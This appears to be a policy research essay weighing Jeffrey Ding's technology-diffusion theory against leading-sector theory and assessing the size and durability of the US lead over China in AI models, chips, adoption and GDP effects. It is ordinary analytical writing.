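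The last of these explains why the process is slow. Factories that ran on steam had one large engine, which drove every machine through shafts and belts. When owners first switched to electricity, they used motors to drive groups of machines and left the layout much as it was. The large gains came after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the whole factory around the work. In *How Embracing New Technologies Defines Great Powers*, an interview by the Brussels think tank ECIPE, Ding says electrification took about four decades to raise productivity across the American economy.

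In Ding's theory, it matters little where the breakthrough happens. Every industry then has to work out its own uses for the technology, which takes large numbers of competent engineers and not just a few brilliant ones. Ding calls the schools and training systems that produce them "GPT skill infrastructure" (GPT here means general-purpose technology). The country with the widest base of such skills adopts the technology more intensively than its rivals and grows slightly faster for decades. It can later turn its economic lead into military and political influence.

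| | Leading-sector theory | Ding's diffusion theory |
|---|---|---|
| When the technology affects power | Soon after the breakthrough | Decades later |
| Source of one state's advantage | Inventing and selling it first | Using it more widely |
| Where growth appears | A few new industries | Most of the economy |
| Helpful institutions | Elite research, protection of secrets | Broad engineering education, ties between universities and firms |

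A technology can add as much to national growth by spreading across many industries as by making one industry grow fast. An industry's contribution to national growth is roughly its share of output multiplied by its own growth rate. An industry that makes up 2 percent of the economy and grows at 20 percent a year therefore adds 0.4 percentage points. A technology that raises productivity by half a percent a year in industries that make up 80 percent of the economy adds the same amount.

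A similar calculation shows why Ding thinks so little of being first. Suppose AI eventually raises a country's output by 30 percent, and the gain arrives evenly over T years. If two otherwise identical states adopt AI at the same speed but one starts L years earlier, the largest gap between them, as a percentage of their original output, is

30 × L / T

If one state starts adopting the technology six months before another and both take 40 years, the gap between them never exceeds 0.4 percent. If they start together but one finishes in 30 years and the other in 40, the gap reaches 7.5 percent in the thirtieth year, 20 times as large. In this simple model both gaps close once the second state finishes, so a lasting advantage would require the technology to keep improving or the faster state to adopt later technologies faster too.

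### Britain, 1780–1840

Ding tested the two theories on three industrial revolutions. In the first, Britain pulled ahead of France and the Netherlands in productivity. Leading-sector theorists usually attribute this to cotton and to inventions such as the spinning jenny and the water frame, both from the 1760s. But *From Laboratory to Hegemony?* (2024), the Foundation for American Innovation's favourable review of the book, points out that British productivity and industrial output didn't start rising steeply until decades later. That delay fits Ding's theory better, because he attributes the rise to the gradual spread of iron machinery and the factory system through many industries.

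Ding also argues that Britain had more people who could build and maintain machines. France trained excellent engineers at elite schools but did little to spread their knowledge. Britain had a flexible apprenticeship system, cheap technical publications and institutes where mechanics could attend evening lectures. Cheap coal is a rival explanation for Britain's success, but Ding replies that the Netherlands also had cheap coal by the time iron machinery took off, yet gained less from it.

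This case separates the two theories less well than the others because Britain led in both invention and use. The spinning jenny, the water frame and James Watt's steam engine were all British. The timing suggests that invention wasn't sufficient, but the case can't show whether Britain would have done as well by adopting another country's machines.

### The United States and Germany, 1870–1914

The second case is a better test because the leading inventor and the fastest adopter were different countries. Germany had the best chemists and dominated world production of synthetic dyes, and the United States sent many of its best students there for doctorates. But American universities such as MIT developed chemical engineering, which broke production down into standard steps, such as crystallisation, that engineers could use in oil refining or food preservation as well as in dye-making. In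 the ECIPE interview, Ding says that the United States overtook Britain in productivity and Germany never did.

Sharma and Goswami (2025), in *Diffusion, innovation and the tech-politics underlying power transitions*, cite some of the book's figures. By 1912, the United States produced twice as much electricity per person as Germany and five times as much as Britain. US GDP grew 5.3-fold between 1870 and 1913, while Britain's grew 2.2-fold. US GDP per person was ahead of Britain's by 1900.

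Much of that difference in GDP had little to do with technology. By Maddison's estimates, the American population grew about 2.4-fold over the same period, partly through immigration, while Britain's grew about 1.45-fold. The ratio of American to British GDP rose by a factor of 2.4, the product of a 1.67-fold rise in relative population and a 1.44-fold rise in relative output per person. Ding's theory is about output per person, while Organski's is about total output, which also depends on population. On Organski's measure, the faster growth of the American population contributed more to the overtaking than the faster growth of output per person.

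The dates also fit poorly with the popular comparison between AI and electricity. Electricity is the most cited example of slow diffusion, but it spread too slowly to cause the United States to overtake Britain, though it may have widened the American lead afterwards. The United States passed Britain in total output before it had any central power stations. If electricity needed four decades to raise productivity, it can't explain the American lead in output per person by 1900 either. Ding's case depends more on an older technology, the use of machine tools to make interchangeable parts, which American manufacturers had been spreading from one industry to the next since before the Civil War.

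Germany's narrower lead was still valuable. Germany fell short on productivity, the outcome that interests Ding, but it was still the main challenger in Europe by 1914. When the British blockade cut off Germany's supply of Chilean nitrates, the German chemical industry made explosives from nitrogen in the air, which helped the country fight on for years. Dominance in one industry can therefore matter a great deal in war even if it hardly affects the national growth rate.

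### Japan, 1960–2000

In the last case, many Americans expected a power transition that never came. By the 1980s, Japan led in semiconductors and consumer electronics and was strong in computer hardware, so leading-sector theory implied that it would overtake the United States. But according to Sharma and Goswami, annual growth in Japan's total factor productivity (the output from given amounts of labour and capital) fell from 2.4 percent between 1983 and 1991 to 0.2 percent in the 1990s. Ding argues that the United States stayed ahead because its businesses adopted computers faster and more widely. In his account, they could do so because American universities had trained far more software engineers and computer scientists.

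Japan's case is strong evidence against the simplest form of leading-sector theory, but weaker evidence that slow diffusion of computers was why Japan fell behind. If computers spread gradually, a difference in how fast they spread should widen the productivity gap between two countries gradually. Japan's productivity growth stopped almost at once, just after its stock and land prices collapsed and left its banks with enormous bad debts. Slow computerisation may have held Japan back later, but it is unlikely to have caused the initial stop.

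The roundtable *Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025), published in the journal *Asia Policy*, contains four reviews of the book and a reply by Ding. One reviewer, David Kang of the University of Southern California, thinks Japan was never likely to catch up, because its population was too small. He also blames a complacent political culture that put off economic reform. By his figures, the Japanese economy grew by only about 1 percent a year between 1990 and 2019.

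Ding replies that Japan's challenge was real. He measures great powers by a combination of economic size and efficiency, as Beckley does, and says that in the early 1990s Japan reached about 85 percent of American GDP per person and 71 percent of total American GDP. These two figures can't be based on the same exchange rate, because Japan had slightly less than half as many people as the United States, so 85 percent per person implies only about 40 percent in total. The 71 percent must be based on market exchange rates at a time when the yen was exceptionally strong.

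Whether Japan reached parity with the United States depends on the measure. By total GDP, it stayed below the parity band at both PPP and market exchange rates, so Kang is right that Japan was never close to overtaking the United States in Organski's sense. By Beckley's index, Japan was at about 34 percent of the American level at PPP but about 107 percent at market rates. Ding can still use the case to show that dominating new industries does not guarantee lasting growth, but it provides little evidence about what stops power transitions.

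### Hindsight and politics

Because there are few great powers, Ding also ran a statistical test on a wider set of countries. He found that countries with a broader base of software skills, measured by the strength of their software-engineering education, tended to use computers more intensively. This supports the link between skills and adoption, but it does not test whether adoption raises productivity or whether productivity leads to power. Cause and effect could also run the other way, since countries that use computers more have more reason to teach programming.

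Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen, two of the roundtable's reviewers, complain that Ding doesn't specify in advance which institutions will spread a technology well, and that he seems to identify them by looking at which countries succeeded. Ding concedes that he gives no precise configuration, and that the institutions have ranged from evening lectures to computer science degrees. He says they all widen the pool of people with the relevant engineering skills. That answer can be tested if researchers measure the pool of skills before they know which country has pulled ahead.

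Daniel Drezner of Tufts University raises the same problem about the technologies themselves. If people can recognise a general-purpose technology only after it has transformed an economy, Ding's theory explains the past but is little help in predicting the future. Ding points to work by Sergio Petralia, who estimates how general a technology is by counting the different classes of patent that mention it. This is a reasonable early indicator, and few people now doubt that AI would score highly on it.

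Showing that AI is a general-purpose technology does not settle which of the two theories applies to it, because the same technology can also be a leading sector. In the second industrial revolution, the candidates for leading sector were steel, electrical equipment, chemicals and cars. The candidates for general-purpose technology were interchangeable manufacture, electrification, chemical processing and the internal combustion engine. Apart from steel and interchangeable manufacture, each pair is really the same technology, listed once as a product to sell and once as something to use. AI is likewise both an industry with enormous revenues and a tool for every other industry.

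Drezner's other main complaint is that the book leaves out politics. Adoption creates losers who may resist it, and few politicians plan decades ahead. Ding agrees that the politics needs more study. He adds that wide adoption benefits many people a little, while a policy that favours one industry benefits a small group with a strong reason to lobby for it. That would explain why governments prefer to back leading sectors even if Ding's theory is correct.

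International rivalry may also affect how fast technology spreads. Ding rejects the idea that foreign threats explain the difference between Japan and the United States, because both countries faced them. Sharma and Goswami think he dismisses this explanation too quickly, because the United States was in a global contest with the Soviet Union and fought several proxy wars, while Japan's worries were regional. The American armed forces also paid for much of the early computer industry, which supports their objection. If rivalry speeds up adoption, an expected power transition could cause some of the technological change that scholars say causes transitions.

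### The United States and China

Ding concludes that the United States is better placed than China to spread AI through its economy. In the ECIPE interview, he counts 159 American universities that meet a low minimum standard for training ordinary AI engineers, and only 29 in China. American academics and companies also publish more AI research together than those of any other country, which he takes as a sign that new ideas reach the people who can apply them. China does better on the usual measures of innovation, such as patents and scientific papers, but Ding argues in a 2023 ChinaTalk interview, *Tech and the Rise and Fall of Great Powers*, that its capacity to spread technology is much weaker than most accounts suggest.

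A count of universities is a crude measure of skills, because it ignores how many engineers each university trains. If the average Chinese university on the list trained five and a half times as many AI engineers as the average American one, the two countries would produce the same number. Ding's standard also leaves out engineers who learn on the job or from free online courses. His case for an American advantage is plausible, but it needs evidence on who uses AI.

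*Who is using AI to code?* (2025) compares the use of AI in coding across countries. The study trained a program to recognise code written with substantial AI help and applied it to more than 80 million contributions to open-source projects in the programming language Python. By the end of 2024, AI was writing about 30 percent of the Python code from American developers, and between 12 and 24 percent in China and four other countries. The Complexity Science Hub, the institute behind the research, reports in *AI is already writing almost one third of new software code* that adoption was slower in China and Russia than elsewhere, while India caught up rapidly from 2023.

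These results fit Ding's expectations fairly well. India had no model near the frontier, yet its programmers took up AI quickly, while China's were slower despite the country's strong AI industry. But the study covers only public code on GitHub, an American website, and Chinese programmers had limited access to the leading American models. Programmers also adopt software tools more readily than almost anyone else, so their behaviour is a poor guide to adoption in hospitals or building firms. The data also end in 2024, before AI agents could complete long programming tasks with little supervision.

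Ding partly accepts the common objection that technology spreads faster now than it did in the age of steam. But he points out that people said the same about computers, which still took decades to show up in productivity statistics. He also separates casual use from intensive use. An employee who experiments with a chatbot, or a Chinese hospital that announces it has integrated a model from the developer DeepSeek, has not necessarily changed how any work gets done.

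Ding also cites research by Dan Andrews, Chiara Criscuolo and Peter Gal, who found that innovations now pass more quickly between the leading firms of different countries, while the gap between those firms and the rest of their own economies has grown. In its 2026 chapter *Connect, adopt, absorb*, the United Nations agency for intellectual property (WIPO) similarly says that digital technologies give poorer countries new access to frontier knowledge but also create new disparities. The chapter draws on Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri, who found that over the past two centuries new technologies have reached poor countries with shorter and shorter delays, but rich countries have increasingly pulled away in how intensively they use them.

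If AI follows this pattern, the AI follower's best companies will soon have models as good as the AI leader's, and the difference in national power will depend on how widely everyone else uses AI. This is a serious argument against counting a short frontier AI lead as power. Ding dates the current era of AI to 2012, when a system called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and drew researchers to deep learning. A delay as long as electricity's, counted from 2012, would last until 2052. Ding expects no huge effect on productivity before 2030, even in the country that adopts AI first.

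However, a state must get a technology before it can spread it. Wei and Solingen fault Ding for paying too little attention to dependence on foreign suppliers and to political barriers to diffusion, which they call firewalls. Sharma and Goswami argue that a country such as India must now develop some frontier technology itself because it can no longer count on open trade. Their point also applies to China. If the AI leader can deny its rival advanced chips or access to the best models, it can slow the rival's adoption as well as its research. Ding thinks American policymakers are too preoccupied with stopping leaks, and that turning away Chinese students damages America's own supply of engineers. He is probably right about the students, but his theory gives no reason to think that blocking a rival's access would fail.

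### A technology that can help to install itself

Wei and Solingen also ask whether AI might be a special case because it can drive its own diffusion. Steam engines and electric motors could not redesign the factories around them, but an AI agent can write the software that connects a model to a company's records, train the staff and suggest better ways to organise their work. In Ding's theory, these are some of the tasks that require so many engineers.

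How much time this saves depends on how much of the process AI can take over. If AI does a share s of the work k times faster and the rest takes as long as before, then

new adoption period = old adoption period × (1 − s + s/k)

Suppose adoption used to take 40 years and AI works ten times faster than people. Adoption would then take 22 years if AI can do half the work, and about 8 if it can do nine-tenths. The work that stays slow includes putting up buildings and power lines, changing laws and persuading people whose jobs are at risk. In the ECIPE interview, the host, Fredrik Erixon, suggests that this slow part may have grown, since sectors such as health care now have far more invested in specialised staff whose skills a new technology could make obsolete.

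Faster adoption makes being first more valuable. In the earlier example, a six-month lead was worth at most 0.4 percent of output when adoption took 40 years, but it is worth up to 1.9 percent when adoption takes 8 years. The advantage of the state that adopts a quarter faster stays at 7.5 percent but arrives in the sixth year instead of the thirtieth. That advantage is now about four times as large as the head start's, down from about 20 times. Both advantages are smaller than the 10 percent gain that did not change whether the United States or China was ahead.

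A larger effect would require the AI leader's models to speed up adoption more than the follower's can. This might happen if reorganising a business needed a level of ability that only the best models had reached. But once the follower's models reached that level, its firms would speed up too, and the leader would again have only a head start. The main way the leader could keep its advantage is by using AI to speed up AI research enough that the follower never catches up.

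AI that does engineers' work could also undermine Ding's case for American success. The 159 universities he cites give the United States an advantage because ordinary engineers are scarce and take years to train. If AI agents can do most of their work, a country with fewer engineers can make up the shortage by running more agents. A broad skill base would then matter less, and the chips and electricity needed to run the agents would matter more.

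The evidence so far suggests that skilled people are still necessary. Complexity Science Hub researchers compared the same programmers at different times and found that experienced developers produced more after adopting AI, while early-career developers had no measurable gain. If that remained true, AI would give an advantage to the countries that already have the largest number of experienced engineers, much as Ding's theory predicts. But the tools studied mostly helped programmers with code they were already writing, so these results are weak evidence about agents that can take on a whole project. Such agents may need far fewer experienced people to direct them.

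## How large is the AI lead, and how long does it last?

The six-month lead in the earlier examples is close to the gap researchers have measured between American and Chinese models. On broad tests, the best Chinese models of 2026 did about as well as American models that were four to eight months older. The United States has a much larger lead in computing power, but China is ahead in electricity and industrial robots.

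### The gap in months

To measure a lead in months, researchers ask how long ago the AI leader first had a model as good as the follower's best model now. They need a single score for each model, because one may be better at mathematics and another at programming. CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, adapted a method from educational testing called item response theory. It treats models as students and tasks as exam questions. If a model has ability θ and a task has difficulty δ, then

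probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

CAISI estimates the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into points. Every extra 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten.

In April 2026, CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, then the strongest Chinese model it had evaluated. The model scored 800 points, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. With a 460-point lead, GPT-5.5 has about 14 times better odds of solving a task, so DeepSeek's model would solve about 39 percent of tasks that GPT-5.5 solves 90 percent of the time. CAISI judged DeepSeek V4 Pro about as capable as GPT-5, which was eight months older.

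The tests DeepSeek chose suggested a gap of only two months. CAISI's estimate is more credible because CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and some of them are private, so developers can't train their models on them. But CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, which also runs the American controls on chip exports, so estimates from outside the government are a useful check. Epoch AI, a research institute, uses a similar method to combine many tests into one index. It found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of 7 months from 2023 to the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

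The gap between American and Chinese models probably narrowed in the summer of 2026. According to CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June, matched an American model from the previous December. In July another Chinese developer, Moonshot AI, announced Kimi K3. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) estimated how far Kimi K3 trailed the US frontier on two indices, one from Epoch AI and one from the testing company Artificial Analysis.

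| Chinese model | Estimate | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Best at each date, 2023–2025 | Epoch AI | 7 on average |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | CAISI | 8 |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI | 6 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's index | 4.4 to 5.3 |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | scaling01, on Artificial Analysis's index | 1.2 to 1.6 |

The two figures for Kimi K3 differ mainly because the indices measure different things. Short coding problems and tasks for AI agents make up 58 percent of Artificial Analysis's index. The blogger considers that index a measure of everyday usefulness and prefers Epoch AI's as a measure of general ability, although Kimi K3's score there was still preliminary. But if Ding is right about how technology affects national power, the lead of a month or two may be more relevant, because everyday usefulness would raise output across an economy.

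The gap also depends on the task. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, reports that Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) found the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, four to seven months behind the leading closed models on cyber tasks, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) nevertheless found that Kimi K3 did badly on the hardest cyber tasks. Kimi K3 exploited none of 41 known software flaws to run any code it chose on the target's computer, the most serious kind of attack, while the best American models did so for 20 on average. A lead that looks small on average can therefore be large in a skill that matters to armed forces.

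### The gap in percent

Many news reports give the gap as a percentage, which makes it sound tiny. According to Stanford's 2026 AI Index, quoted in Business Today (2026), the gap has "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7 percent ahead in March. Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at 6 percent in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year, according to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). The state-owned newspaper China Daily put it at about 3 percent in October, in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

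These percentages are hard to interpret. The 2025 AI Index took its comparison from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose between two answers without knowing which model wrote which. The best models there score around 1,500 points. If the 2.7 percent lead is on the same scale, it amounts to about 40 points, and people would prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time.

A percentage gap also depends on where the scale starts, and these scales have no natural zero. On CAISI's scale, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 37 percent below GPT-5.5. Adding 1,000 points to every score would shrink that gap to 20 percent without bringing the models any closer in ability. On Epoch AI's index, Kimi K3 scored 155.5 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 160, a gap of only 2.8 percent. At the rate the American frontier had been advancing, those 4.5 points equaled nearly four months of progress.

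### Unreleased models

Most public comparisons leave out models that developers have kept to themselves. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organisations access to its Mythos Preview model because it feared that people would use the model for cyberattacks (Council on Foreign Relations, *AI's Economic Winners*, 2026). Anthropic's own employees had been able to use it since February.

CAISI compared Mythos Preview with GLM-5.2. On graduate-level science questions, Mythos Preview scored 93 percent and GLM-5.2 scored 91 percent. But when the models had to rewrite whole programs in a different programming language, Mythos Preview's versions passed 80 percent of the checks and GLM-5.2's passed 42 percent. A comparison based only on exam questions would have missed most of the American lead.

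An unreleased model changes how long the follower will need to match the leader's best model, but not necessarily how many months behind the follower is now. Kimi K3 was about as good as American models from early 2026, whether or not Anthropic had something better. The blogger scaling01 estimated that Chinese models would reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027, 11 months after its launch, with a range of roughly 9 to 14 months. The time needed to catch up is more useful for judging national power, because it is how long the AI leader has a capability to itself. Estimates of it are also much less certain, since they depend on past trends continuing.

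Keeping a model secret limits how much it adds to national power. Its developer can use it for research, and the government may get access, but hospitals and factories can't adopt it. The United States could therefore be nearly a year ahead in the best model its laboratories have, but only a few months ahead in the models its economy can use.

### Why the same number of months can mean a larger gap

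If a follower always trails by the same number of months, the gap in capability depends on how fast the leader is improving:

gap in points = points gained per year × months behind / 12

Epoch AI found that the frontier on its index rose by 14 points a year after September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Non-reasoning models improved by only 6 points a year. A seven-month lag therefore equals a gap of 3.5 points at the slower pace and about 8 points at the faster one. If progress sped up to 28 points a year, the same lag would equal a gap of about 16 points.

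The AI lead seems to have shrunk much more in months than in points on Epoch AI's index. In December 2025, the best Chinese model was about 9 points behind the best American one, and the lag had averaged seven months. Epoch AI found that in the first months of 2026, the best open-weight models were only four months behind closed ones on average but still trailed by 8 points. The comparison is loose because open-weight models and Chinese models are not quite the same group.

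The same lag in months leaves a follower further behind in capability when progress is faster. According to scaling01, the best models can now handle programming tasks that take people twice as long as those they could handle about four months ago. If that pace continues, when the leader's models can do tasks that take people 32 hours, a follower eight months behind can do 8-hour tasks. If the length doubled every two months instead, the same follower could do only 2-hour tasks.

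The follower gets each capability eight months later in both cases, so the larger gap affects the balance of power only if the leader's gains outlast those eight months.

### Chips, electricity, researchers and robots

A lead in models is one part of a lead in AI. Colin Kahl, a former senior Pentagon official, distinguishes four areas of competition in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026): the most advanced models, computing infrastructure, influence over the technologies and standards that other countries use, and the use of AI in physical systems such as robots and weapons. He argues that an edge in one does not automatically carry over to the others. The table gives figures from Kahl for computing power, from the International Federation of Robotics for robots, and from CFR for the rest.

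| | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the world's AI computing power | about 70% | about 10% |
| Private investment in AI, 2024 | $109 billion | $9.3 billion |
| Electricity generation (United States = 1) | 1 | 2 |
| Share of the world's top AI researchers, by employer | 32% | 37% |
| New industrial robots, 2024 | about 34,000 | about 295,000 |

Private investment figures leave out spending by the Chinese government, which CFR says put an estimated $900 billion into AI, quantum technology and biotechnology over a decade. The US lead in private investment has grown since 2024, with US investment reaching $285.9 billion in the AI Index's latest count (Caixin Global, 2026). China receives nearly 70 percent of the world's AI patents, but many patents are worth little.

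Kahl expects American firms to sell the most advanced AI services, while Chinese firms spread cheaper models abroad and build AI into machines and factories. Prices support this forecast. On the online marketplace OpenRouter, American models cost up to 17 times as much as comparable Chinese ones, according to Huxiu's *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守”* (2026), a Chinese translation of a report by CNAS, a Washington think tank.

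The layers are less separate than Kahl suggests, because electricity runs the chips and the chips train the models. But the United States has gained a lead of only a few months in models from having seven times China's computing power. Computing power may matter more for running models than for training them. If two countries have equally good models, the one with seven times the computing power can run about seven times as many copies for its firms, ministries and armed forces. That is a broader advantage than a slightly better model, and it takes a rival much longer to match.

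The United States does not fully control its lead in chips. Nvidia, the American company that designs most advanced AI chips, depends on critical minerals that come mainly from China. Both governments have used control of such supplies as leverage, so China could damage the American lead in computing power without catching up in chips.

A country can have the best models without using AI widely. CFR cites a Microsoft study that ranked the United States 24th in the share of people who used generative AI in the second half of 2025. The United Arab Emirates and Singapore were near the top, although neither leads the world in building models. The ranking counts anyone who used AI at all, so it is weak evidence about the intensive use that matters in Ding's theory.

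Even a country that adopts AI quickly may keep only part of the gain. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (RAND, 2026), Jackson argues that the benefits of advanced AI will arrive over many years, and that accidents and disruption will offset some of them. A country that adopts AI later but manages these risks better could overtake an early leader. This is plausible if the losses are large, but Jackson's scenarios are hypothetical and don't establish how large they will be.

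### How a follower catches up

Following is easier than leading because the leader has already shown what works. A follower can read published research and skip experiments that failed elsewhere. It can also learn to get more from older chips. *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Kritik Bakış, 2026), an American strategy essay, lists how easy it is to catch up as one of three major uncertainties about AI, along with whether AI will lead to superintelligence and whether China is really racing to the frontier.

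Another method is distillation, in which a developer puts perhaps millions of questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to give similar answers. The developer can also have the stronger model grade the weaker one's work. Anthropic has repeatedly traced such efforts to Chinese laboratories. The blogger scaling01 notes that since the autumn of 2025, leading Chinese developers have improved faster than American ones on Artificial Analysis's index despite having fewer chips. Distillation could explain this, but so could the ordinary advantages of following a leader, or a focus on skills that the index happens to test.

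Distillation may also explain why Kimi K3 was so uneven, as The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests. A distilled model can learn only from answers its developer can collect, and American companies restrict how much their models help with cyberattacks. A follower that relied on distillation would therefore catch up first in ordinary office work and coding, and last in the skills the leader restricts most.

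When a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, every country gets access to the model at once. Moonshot planned to publish Kimi K3's weights within two weeks of announcing it. Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models are about four months behind the frontier, so a country with no AI developers of its own can be only that far behind if it has enough chips. In access to models alone, the American lead over Brazil is hardly larger than the lead over China. However, American companies keep the weights of their best models secret, so China can't get those models directly in this way.

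A spy who stole the leading model's weights could close the gap immediately, but the spy's country would not necessarily have the data, chips and expertise to build the next model. Researchers who change jobs take some of that expertise with them, including what their old employer never published. China depends less on recruiting them than it once did, because its organisations already employ more of the top researchers than American organisations do.

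### What keeps the gap open

American developers have more money for large experiments, and they can hide their methods and block accounts that appear to be distilling their models. They also use their best models to speed up research on new ones, but followers can do the same. According to scaling01, Kimi K3 was as good as any American model at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which speeds up experiments. A lead in AI research tools therefore must be large to keep a follower from catching up.

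The US government's main tool for preserving its AI lead is control over exports of advanced chips, and its policy has shifted back and forth. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its second most powerful chip, the H200, to approved Chinese customers. Chinese companies could also use American chips by renting them in data centres abroad. In November 2026, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security issued a rule to restrict these rentals. Its stated purpose is to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipping chips (BIS, 2026).

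The BIS interim final rule on remote access to GPUs took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), advanced chips now require a licence if a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. The rule also extends licence requirements to chips bound for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that buyers there will pass them on. Qualifying buyers with headquarters in the United States are exempt from the second requirement.

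The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the rule and the campaign against distillation as a serious threat to Chinese developers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives details from unnamed sources. Z.ai had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November. Better defences against distillation had already helped delay it, and the chip rule could push it into 2027. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to take a year or more between releases if it loses all access to computing power abroad.

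Longer intervals between releases would widen the average gap even if each new model were as close to the frontier as before. Suppose a company releases a model every six months, and each one is four months behind on the day it comes out. The company's lag grows to ten months before the next release and averages seven. With a year between releases, the lag grows to 16 months and averages ten.

China's overall lag would probably grow less, because its companies release models at different times. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American frontier companies with dozens of strong Chinese ones. The rule could hurt many of the Chinese companies at once, but some have alternatives. Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect and says a new design lets the model match others about three or four times its size. The first reports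 on the rule suggest a longer American lead in 2027, but they are only weeks old and assume that Chinese developers find no substitute for the chips they lose. If China produced enough competitive chips of its own, American export controls would lose most of their effect.

### Companies hold the lead

Comparing countries hides the fact that private companies build the models. In July 2026, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models ahead of Kimi K3 on Artificial Analysis's index, so the American lead on that index would have disappeared if both companies had fallen behind. The essay from Kritik Bakış points out that the US government does not own the leading laboratories or decide what they build.

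The lead belongs to the United States mainly in the sense that its government has authority over the companies. It can buy their services, restrict whom they sell to, and get early or special access. CAISI tested Mythos Preview without some of the safeguards that ordinary users face. These powers don't necessarily let Washington direct the companies' work as it directs its armed forces, and how far it could mobilise the companies depends on its political capacity.

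The companies also sell to much of the world. A bank in Germany or Japan can often use a new American model on the same day as a bank in New York. In those cases American firms have no head start, although most of the developer's profits go to the United States. Washington's advantage over its allies is that it could cut off their access. The United States has a more direct advantage over China, whose access is already restricted, but it lasts only until Chinese developers offer models that are as good.

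## How much can AI change output, population and political capacity?

A frontier AI lead adds to a state's power only if AI can change the components of power. *An Exploration of AI and Power Transition Theory*, a preprint posted in August 2026 on the American Political Science Association's server, argues that AI affects population, the economy and political capacity, the theory's three components of power. The argument is conceptual, so other evidence is needed to show how large each effect is, how fast it arrives and whether it is greater for one state than the other.

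In Organski's theory the three inputs multiply one another:

power = population × output per person × political capacity

If AI raised a state's output per person by 10 percent and its political capacity by 5 percent, the state's power would rise by 15.5 percent. If a rival made the same gains, their relative power would not change.

### What AI has added to growth so far

AI has raised American GDP mainly through companies' spending on it. The economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 percent in the third quarter of 2026. Wiseman (2026), in *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter*, reports that business investment grew at a rate of 12.7 percent and investment in information processing equipment at 37.4 percent.

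Much of that equipment came from abroad, and GDP excludes what other countries produce. The economist Menzie Chinn calculated in *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (Econbrowser, 2026) that investment in computers and software added about as much to growth that quarter as imports of computers and chips subtracted. He didn't separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, so AI's total contribution was probably somewhat above zero.

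Estimates for earlier periods are higher. GlobeSt (2026), a property news site, reports that AI-related investment added about 0.9 percentage points to growth in the first three quarters of 2025, or 0.4 to 0.5 points after deducting imports. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) reports that three Federal Reserve economists put the contribution for the first quarter of 2026 at 0.73 points out of 2.1, after deducting imports. Their estimate includes power infrastructure as well as data centres.

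Even these net figures may overstate the gain. Baker (2026) argues in *Five Takeaways from the Third Quarter GDP Report* that AI is crowding out other investment. Businesses in parts of the country can't find construction workers, and investment in buildings other than data centres has fallen since the start of 2025. Baker also thinks AI has lifted consumer spending by raising share prices. That would make AI's contribution larger, but the boost to spending would reverse if share prices fell.

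GDP calculations rightly deduct imports, but this can make GDP a misleading measure of power. An imported chip still adds to the computing capacity on American soil, which the government could use in an emergency. The AI boom has probably increased American capabilities more than it has increased GDP.

Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, found that AI's effect on productivity growth across the American economy was still small. Productivity growth has picked up lately, but they think the causes probably predate the spread of generative AI. CFR quotes Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, saying much the same in March 2026. Most of the analysis by Carollo and colleagues dates from June 2026, and AI agents have improved since then, so the effect may already be larger.

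The delay is normal for a general-purpose technology. *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026) describes the usual order, in which the technology gets better and cheaper, firms then invest in it and adopt it, and productivity rises measurably across the economy only after that. The United States seems to be in the middle of this process. *Tracking AI's Contribution to GDP Growth* (Rubinton and Patro, 2026) reports that 55 percent of Americans and 37 percent of American workers used generative AI in August 2025.

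Firms have been slower to build AI into their operations. The White House Council of Economic Advisers' *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026) reports that 45 percent of companies in one business index paid for AI subscriptions. But in a Census Bureau survey in September 2025, only about 10 percent of firms used AI to produce goods or services, up from less than 4 percent two years earlier. Use was similarly low in Europe, where only 7 percent of firms used AI significantly, according to a European Central Bank survey of more than 5,000 firms that CFR cites.

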